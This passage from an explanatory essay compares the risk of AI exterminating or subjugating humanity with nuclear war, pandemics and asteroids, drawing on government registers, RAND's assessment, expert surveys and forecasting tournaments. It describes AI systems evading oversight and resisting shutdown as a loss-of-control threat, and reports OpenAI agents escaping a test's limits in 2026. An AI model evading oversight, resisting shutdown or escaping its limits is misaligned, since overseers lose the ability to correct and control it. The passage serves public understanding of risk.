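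The 2026 guide likewise presents AI as making other risks worse, for example by automating cyberattacks so that less skilled people can carry them out. Its new technology entries concern failures of digital systems and attacks on data infrastructure. The government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, so the published matrix does not show everything officials have considered.

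Some officials have considered loss of control. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include it, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk and that the science department had a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Narayan (2026), a minister in that department, said in another written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts took the possibility seriously. In the House of Lords debate *Superintelligent AI*, one member quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

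The British government has scenarios for extermination or subjugation by AI, but it keeps them in a specialist register, separate from the list that local planners use. This makes sense if preventing the disaster is a job for AI specialists, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how officials weigh AI against other dangers.

### The American law and RAND's six hazards

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The two agencies turned to a research centre that RAND, an American policy institute, runs for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI alongside asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

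The law specifies threats from "emerging technologies", and the RAND team chose to focus on AI and synthetic biology. They define AI as computer systems that perform tasks at or near human level, such as recognising speech, solving problems and making decisions, so the term covers much more than superintelligence.

They also had to decide what counts as a catastrophe. The Act reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, so permanent rule by machines would be catastrophic under it but not existential. Willis and colleagues thought counting deaths was not enough, so they assessed harm under four headings: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and "reduced human capability", which includes people's loss of control over their surroundings. Subjugation fits the last heading well, and their summary lists "human disempowerment" among the possible results of AI.

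Their findings on likelihood look like this:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | about once in 15,000 years | steady or falling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | about once in 10 million years | steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | rising |
| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4 °C | rising |
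| Pandemic | no single figure; depends on human behaviour and medical progress | rising |
| AI | "deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions about safety and use | appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |

The risk from natural hazards is steady or falling, while human activity is increasing the risk from the others. Willis and colleagues attribute the changes to the pace of technological change, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development that destabilise societies, and the way hazards affect one another. They could not confidently measure the change in risk from AI.

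Their account of what AI might do puts existing dangers first. AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, and could destabilise governments, economies and essential infrastructure. In a chart that compares the hazards by geographical reach and quality of evidence, they plot "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks. By the first phrase they mean, roughly, a machine with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with people's. That separation is useful, because the evidence for one tells a reader little about the other. A record of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, would not show that a machine could escape control for good. (RAND later studied extinction by AI on its own, with more attention to the means.)

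### Why RAND left out the odds

One reason Willis and colleagues give for not ranking the six hazards by probability is the shortage of evidence. AI risk is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. Asking experts for estimates in a structured way can sometimes fill such a gap, but the team thought it would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and they would have had little confidence in the resulting numbers.

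The other reason, Willis and colleagues argue, is that comparing the probabilities of the six hazards would hide more than it revealed, because the hazards come from very different processes, which researchers know about in very different ways. People often compare risks by their expected loss, which requires a probability for each. Willis and colleagues instead asked how each disaster would unfold, what harm it would do, how good the evidence was and where people could intervene. Describing the steps that lead to a disaster can be useful even when nobody can say how probable the whole sequence is, because people might be able to stop it at any step.

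They also warn that low confidence in an account of how a catastrophe leads to collapse or extinction means that a better understanding could easily raise or lower the estimate, not that the outcome is improbable.

Without probabilities, a government dividing its money and attention among hazards may favour those with the best evidence, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. RAND leans slightly towards the better-documented hazards, because it recommends plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate and more research where it is not. But it also asks planners to adapt to uncertainties that research cannot remove. RAND identifies AI as a risk worth studying and controlling but does not say how much of the budget it should get.

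The options for dealing with AI also differ from those for the other hazards. Willis and colleagues list building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to undo a system's deployment, all of which come before the disaster or in its early stages. They suggest ways to respond and recover, such as stocking food or organising evacuations, for every hazard except AI, where they mark this "not applicable" because the paths and outcomes are too uncertain. FEMA, which Congress put in charge, mainly handles response and recovery, so it has the least to offer on AI.

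RAND announced the report in its newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, about ten months after the legal deadline for reporting to Congress. After the assessment, the Act calls for a strategy to protect the population in a catastrophe, to go with the government's existing operational plans, and a national exercise to test that strategy. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* describes the original bill, which would also have asked a committee to judge whether the plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk.

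The law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823*, requires a new report every ten years after the first. That is often enough for supervolcanoes, but AI systems have already changed greatly in the two years since RAND finished its work, and the next report is not due until about 2033.

### Thirtieth over two years, fifth over ten

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, ranks risks by asking people about them. For its 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts on 33 risks. Its lists for the next two and ten years rank the risks by severity, so they do not say how probable anything is. AI has an entry called "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and two neighbouring entries cover disinformation and weak cyber security. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) gives AI's two positions, and the World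 Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) gives the others:

| Risk | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |

AI climbs 25 places between the two lists of 33 risks, more than any other risk. Both lists rank the same entry in the same survey, so the climb shows fairly clearly how the time horizon affects the ranking. A planner looking two years ahead would put AI near the bottom, while one looking ten years ahead would put it near the top. The climb is large, though some of it is relative, since a risk can rise because others fall.

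AI does not always rank lower over a shorter horizon. The World Economic Forum also asked about 2026 itself, and AI came eighth (*Global Risks Report 2026*, 2026). Only 4% of respondents chose it, however, so this ranking is hard to compare with the two severity rankings.

The "adverse outcomes" ranked fifth could include unemployment, faulty decisions or autonomous weapons, so it would be wrong to cite the ranking as an expert verdict on machine takeover. The Forum's discussion of new technology mentions labour markets, information and weapons. Some respondents may have been thinking of extinction, but the ranking doesn't show how many. Disinformation and cyber security have their own entries, so those two harms probably contributed less to AI's place than they otherwise would have.

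The rest of the ten-year list also suggests that respondents were not ranking threats to survival. The top ten in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) includes inequality and pollution but not armed conflict between states, which could involve nuclear weapons.

### The Doomsday Clock

In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, closer than at any time since 1947 (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock represents how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. The Bulletin's experts set it by judgement, and the setting is not a probability. Because one clock covers all the dangers, nobody can work out how much of the change was due to AI.

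In a passage that Common Dreams (2026) quotes, the Bulletin lists the "potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, misused biotechnology and "other apocalyptic dangers". But the statement's section on AI begins with more familiar problems, such as language models that invent facts and the use of these models in critical processes. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) pairs AI with disinformation in its summary of the threats. The statement supports the view that AI adds to global danger, but it is weak evidence about robots or AI taking over.

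### Loss of control and the bills in Congress

The clearest official treatment of this risk comes from a series of reports devoted entirely to AI, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts brought together the evidence on general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the contents. The report is therefore a scientific assessment with government backing, but the governments have not necessarily endorsed every finding.

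Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate risk from misuse and ordinary unreliability. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), they say AI systems might operate outside anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, but experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues do not rank the risk or give an agreed probability for it.

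In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test. A parliamentary committee raised the incident with the British AI minister in a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Escaping a test falls far short of taking permanent control of humanity's future, but it gives those compiling a risk register their first real case from which to build a modest scenario. That scenario would still be of little use for assessing the risk of extermination, and they might well list it with the cyberattacks.

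Lawmakers in Washington have begun to respond by proposing government powers over the companies that build AI systems. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They include Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

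The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to the machine entry. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. The government could also demand limits on how fast the models' abilities grow. These measures aim at prevention, the stage at which RAND found most of the options for AI, and they go much further than listing the risk in a register. But a power to block "dangerous" models would also apply to models that help people make weapons or break into computers, so the bills do not prove that Congress expects a takeover. None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

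## What odds do surveys give it beside nuclear war, plagues and asteroids?

Officials rarely assign a probability to extermination or subjugation by AI, so the odds people quote come from surveys and individual researchers. Most of the surveys cover only AI, but a few researchers have asked the same people about AI, war and disease in the same terms. Their results are the most useful for judging where AI belongs in a catalogue of risks.

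### Eight hazards at Oxford in 2008

In their informal survey of July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford participants about eight hazards before 2100, each at three levels of severity. The medians were:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
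| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

Survey participants rated AI and nanotechnology weapons as the joint most likely causes of human extinction. AI ranked only seventh of eight risks for killing at least a million people, above a nanotechnology accident. Participants thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. The change was even larger for natural pandemics, which they thought were six times as likely as AI to kill a million people but only one-hundredth as likely to kill everyone.

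The order flips because participants expected most disasters to stop before they killed everyone, and expected this much less of AI. Any disaster that causes extinction also kills a million people. Dividing the last figure in a row by the first therefore gives a rough conditional probability, the chance that a disaster of that kind kills everyone if it kills at least a million. For AI this is 50%. It is 20% for nanotechnology weapons, about 7% for an engineered pandemic, about 3% for nuclear war and less than 0.1% for a natural pandemic. (The arithmetic is only approximate, because the person in the middle of one column need not be in the middle of another.)

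Sandberg and Bostrom did not report people's reasons, but they probably thought that an epidemic slows down as the remaining people become immune or harder to reach, and that a war ends when one side gives up or runs out of weapons. A superintelligence, unlike a virus or a warhead, might look for survivors. AI's medians for a billion dead and for extinction are both 5%, which implies almost no chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people and then stops. Pamlin and Armstrong later made much the same assumption when they gave AI equal figures for their two levels of impact.

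The figure for a million dead is low for a different reason. Wars and pandemics of that size have happened many times, so participants could be fairly sure of another, but nobody had seen an AI disaster of any size. If AI systems begin to cause moderately large disasters, the left-hand figure should rise, but the right-hand one won't necessarily.

AI's rank can therefore depend on a catalogue's threshold, even if everyone agrees about the odds. AI would be near the bottom of this list if the catalogue included any disaster that killed at least a million people, and at the top if it included only extinction.

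Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. That would have inflated the medians, probably most for the hazards that sounded fanciful. The survey didn't list asteroids, but a few participants wrote them in under "other risks", along with climate disasters and a totalitarian world government. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding AI and similar technologies, while others wanted a crash programme to get them into the right hands first.

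### Ord's estimates, with asteroids included

The philosopher Toby Ord gave figures for a longer list in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, records them as follows:

| Hazard | Chance by 2120 | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 1 in 10 |
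| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks, including nanotechnology | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All existential risks | 17% | 1 in 6 |

Ord's category of unaligned AI closely matches extermination or subjugation by AI, and it accounts for more than half of the total risk he estimates. He thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's future, and 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid.

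The Oxford participants had put the risk from AI only five times above that from nuclear war. Ord's ratio is larger because he thought humanity much more likely to recover from a nuclear war, and he was also somewhat more worried about AI. The difference in definitions does not explain the gap, since Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. That should make his figure for nuclear war higher than theirs, but it is ten times lower.

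Ord wrote that his figures were meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for an asteroid impact was nearly the same as his, but even the order of magnitude is disputed for AI. Aird's database includes a reply to Ord by James Fodor, who put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor considered only one route to disaster and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. He offered it mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

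The philosopher William MacAskill, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, put existential risk from all causes this century at about 1%, a tenth of Ord's figure for AI alone. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, estimated in 2019 that a failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. Aird also warns that many of these people had probably seen one another's estimates, so the figures near 10% are not independent evidence.

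### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, ran a much more careful comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

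The organisers used two thresholds. In a "catastrophe", more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. In "extinction", fewer than 5,000 people remain. Karger and colleagues, who wrote the institute's report in 2023, gave these medians for the period to 2100, where "specialists" means experts on the hazard in question:

| Hazard | Catastrophe, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters |
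|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups thought extinction by a natural pathogen less likely than extinction by an engineered one.

The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. On engineered pathogens, the two groups differ by a factor of 100, so a large gap between specialists and generalists is not unique to AI. Specialists may know more about the danger they study, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already worried.

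Despite this gap, both groups ranked AI first among extinction risks. The superforecasters also reproduced the reversal seen fourteen years earlier, in 2008, even though the methods were much better this time. They thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

The superforecasters are the most sceptical large group to have compared these hazards, and they put the risk from AI at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is thousands of times higher than Ord's figure for an asteroid. A reader who trusts the superforecasters over the specialists would therefore still rank AI well above asteroids as a threat to human survival.

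The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no participant had seen an AI system do a day's work on its own. The two groups argued for months but hardly moved closer on AI. The institute later arranged longer discussions between small groups of sceptics and worried experts, and most participants kept their original views. In 2025 it scored the short-range questions that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Faster progress makes superintelligence more likely this century but does not settle how dangerous it would be, so there is no simple way to use these results to correct the 3% or the 0.38%.

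### Surveys about AI alone

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. One of his questions concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, an outcome close to subjugation. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

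Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and got 170 responses. They first asked respondents to assume that someone builds a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for the worst outcome was 18%, but it varied a lot between the groups:

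- 24% among people at two conferences on human-level AI
- 18% among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 8% among the 100 most cited AI authors
- 6% among members of the Greek association for AI

The more technical groups were less worried, although people at the conferences on human-level AI also did mostly technical work. These figures are means, so a few very high answers can raise them considerably. They are also conditional on such a machine being built, but this makes little difference over the long run, because the median respondent gave a 90% chance of that happening by 2075.

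In a later survey of AI researchers, published in 2017, the median probability given to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. In 2023, AI Impacts, an American research group, ran the largest survey of this kind, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

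The mean is more than three times the median because the answers are widely spread. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of them run from 0% to 70%. A headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of doom" therefore gives the median answer of a very divided profession. Many respondents thought the risk was negligible, and a substantial minority put it above one in six.

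Only some of the researchers answered this exact question, but the others answered close variants. The organisers explain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey that every respondent considered outcomes similar to extinction in two ways. The survey used four versions of the question, one of them limited to 100 years. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth.

Like the machine entry, the 2023 question covers both extermination and subjugation, but it is broader because "AI advances" could also cause extinction through misuse. Respondents gave one figure for both outcomes, so readers can't tell how many feared death and how many feared permanent loss of control.

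In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI, while almost none named malicious use. These answers are weak evidence about the risk itself. Kauk thinks they largely reflect what people have written, including published expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the models' answers vary less than the experts' do, anyone who asks a chatbot for the odds may think the experts agree more than they do.

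### A million deaths or $100 billion

The highest figures come from a survey with a much lower threshold, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their own field.

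If governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts gave these average probabilities of a catastrophic result from the five most severe risks:

| Risk from AI | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

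"Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The money threshold is quite low, since Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. An AI system that wrecked a stock exchange could qualify without hurting anyone. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" is also wide, covering harm from malicious people, technical failures and AI systems with the wrong goals. None of the five rows is specifically about AI exterminating or subjugating humanity.

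The closest match to extermination or subjugation by AI is a separate risk called "AI misalignment". The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take practical precautions, and about 17% if they do not. These figures forecast a very bad event within five years rather than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 24 figures as if they were separate chances, because one disaster might fall under several headings.

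They compare their results with those of the 2022 tournament, whose participants gave a chance of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The tournament used a higher threshold, roughly 800 million deaths, so the two groups were forecasting different events. Some of the difference could also come from three years of rapid progress in AI or from the choice of experts, but nobody can separate these causes from the difference in thresholds.

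The surveys differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Suppose a superintelligent system escapes control in 2029 and kills two million people before engineers shut it down. Saeri and colleagues would count that as a catastrophe, and it would meet the lowest threshold in the 2008 survey. It would not count in the tournament, Ord's table or the 2023 survey of researchers.

If machines took permanent control in 2090 without killing anyone, that would count for Ord and for the researchers surveyed in 2023, but not for the Oxford participants or the tournament forecasters, who were estimating deaths. If AI killed everyone in 2150, only surveys without a time limit, such as those of 2012–13 and 2023, would include it. Someone could therefore give each survey a different answer and still be consistent, as Ruth was.

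### The statements of September 2026

The odds became front-page news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems pursue the right goals, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

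This figure is much more alarming than Ord's, although both are about 10%, because Ord's covers a century. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would reach 65% over a hundred years. Hubinger probably does not expect a constant risk, since he was worried about a particular period in which AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. His estimate is at least 26 times that of the superforecasters in 2022, and it covers a small fraction of the time.

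Hubinger's worry is about future AI systems. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which reposts a BBC report, notes that he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how future ones might kill everyone. In his job he sees up close how well current safety methods work, which is a reason to take his worry seriously. But without that explanation, outsiders cannot check which steps to extinction he thinks are likely.

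Such a figure is often called a person's "p(doom)", meaning his or her own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The figures that circulated that autumn varied accordingly:

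| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no date |
| Marcus Williams, AI researcher | 70% | within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | about 50% | no date |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | about 20% | "doom", no date |
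| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure | less likely than nuclear holocaust |

Nanda's estimate comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He called a risk of that size "ridiculously high". The figures for Irving and Williams appear in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman. Klainerman considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone and doubts that AI systems can keep improving themselves without human ideas, but he gives no probability of his own.

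The people in the table do not represent AI researchers in general, because journalists and essayists quote people who have said something striking. Several of them also distrust the numbers. Scribner quotes Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimate too. Axios adds that people inside an AI company may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty rather than because they calculated it.

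Other statements that month gave no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". A survey question about extinction alone would miss much of what worries him, because he expects subjugation under those conditions and treats mass death as a possible further step.

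LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the only person in the table who compared AI with another entry in the catalogues. He agreed that any estimate is a wild guess, but called AI doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. By contrast, the Oxford participants, Ord and both groups in the tournament all rated AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

But a nuclear holocaust need not kill everyone. If LeCun meant a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, he was comparing it with the end of humanity, and a lesser disaster is naturally more likely than a greater one. On that reading, he agrees with the superforecasters about the order, since their medians are 4% for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction by AI. Someone could accept this comparison and still rank AI first among threats to human survival.

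### What the public thinks

Polls show that many Americans take the risk from AI seriously. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Hubinger's statement. In that poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The two polls used different wording, so they do not show whether fear rose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another poll from September 2026, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

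These pollsters offered words instead of percentages, and a "moderate" risk of human extinction could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked for probabilities from the audience at a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used nearly the same question as the 2023 survey of researchers, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median, to the 60–80% range. People who attend a talk on such a book aren't typical of the public, and many in this audience had already read a good deal about the subject.

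## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the AI researchers', although both groups answered nearly the same question. A gap like that can come from who answers, how the question is worded, which causes it names, and the scale on which people answer. Researchers have measured all four effects, and one is far larger than any disagreement between the groups in the 2022 tournament. These effects mostly distort the size of the figures and have less influence on how people rank the dangers.

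### Who answers

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience about the 2023 statement that puts extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. Progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably self-selection. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and only 89 of the roughly 180 people who came completed both questionnaires.

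The event lasted about an hour. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers' estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points, more than twice the researchers' median estimate. Soares's arguments may have been good, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, but an estimate that moves so far in an hour probably had little basis to begin with.

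Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the 2008 Oxford survey's results, which may have had a similar effect. If 20 of 50 participants left a box blank to mean zero, the median of all 50 answers would lie about a sixth of the way up the 30 written answers, not halfway. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many blanks there were, so nobody can correct for them.

AI Impacts took more care with its 2023 survey of researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 15% of the people they contacted replied. A response rate that low could bias the results substantially, but they kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly worried people, offered $50 for taking part, and found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

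None of this helps if AI researchers as a whole are unrepresentative. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and that such people will naturally take its dangers seriously too. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could also lower the estimates, because someone who thought AI research was likely to kill everyone might well choose another job.

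### Five per cent or ten, depending on the wording

Grace and colleagues used three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and assigned one at random to each researcher:

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
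| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The means are much closer together than the medians. Many people probably answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, and it would be unwise to base an argument on that difference.

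Wording has a larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is hard to justify, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. This uncertainty also affects any forecast of extinction by a particular year, since that depends partly on when such machines arrive.

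The three questions also don't specify what people will do to prevent the disaster. The Harvard audience was told to assume largely unimpeded development, which may have pushed the answers up, but the researchers had to make their own assumption. Two researchers who agreed completely about the technology could give very different answers if one expected strict regulation and the other expected none.

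### Percentages or odds

The largest effect comes from an experiment on the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to give estimates in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes U.S. president.

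| Question | Median in percentages | Median in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. After reading the examples about lightning and presidents, the same person may think that "very unlikely" means one in several million.

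AI's share of the danger hardly changed, however. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. This comparison is rough, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats, but almost no idea what probability to give it.

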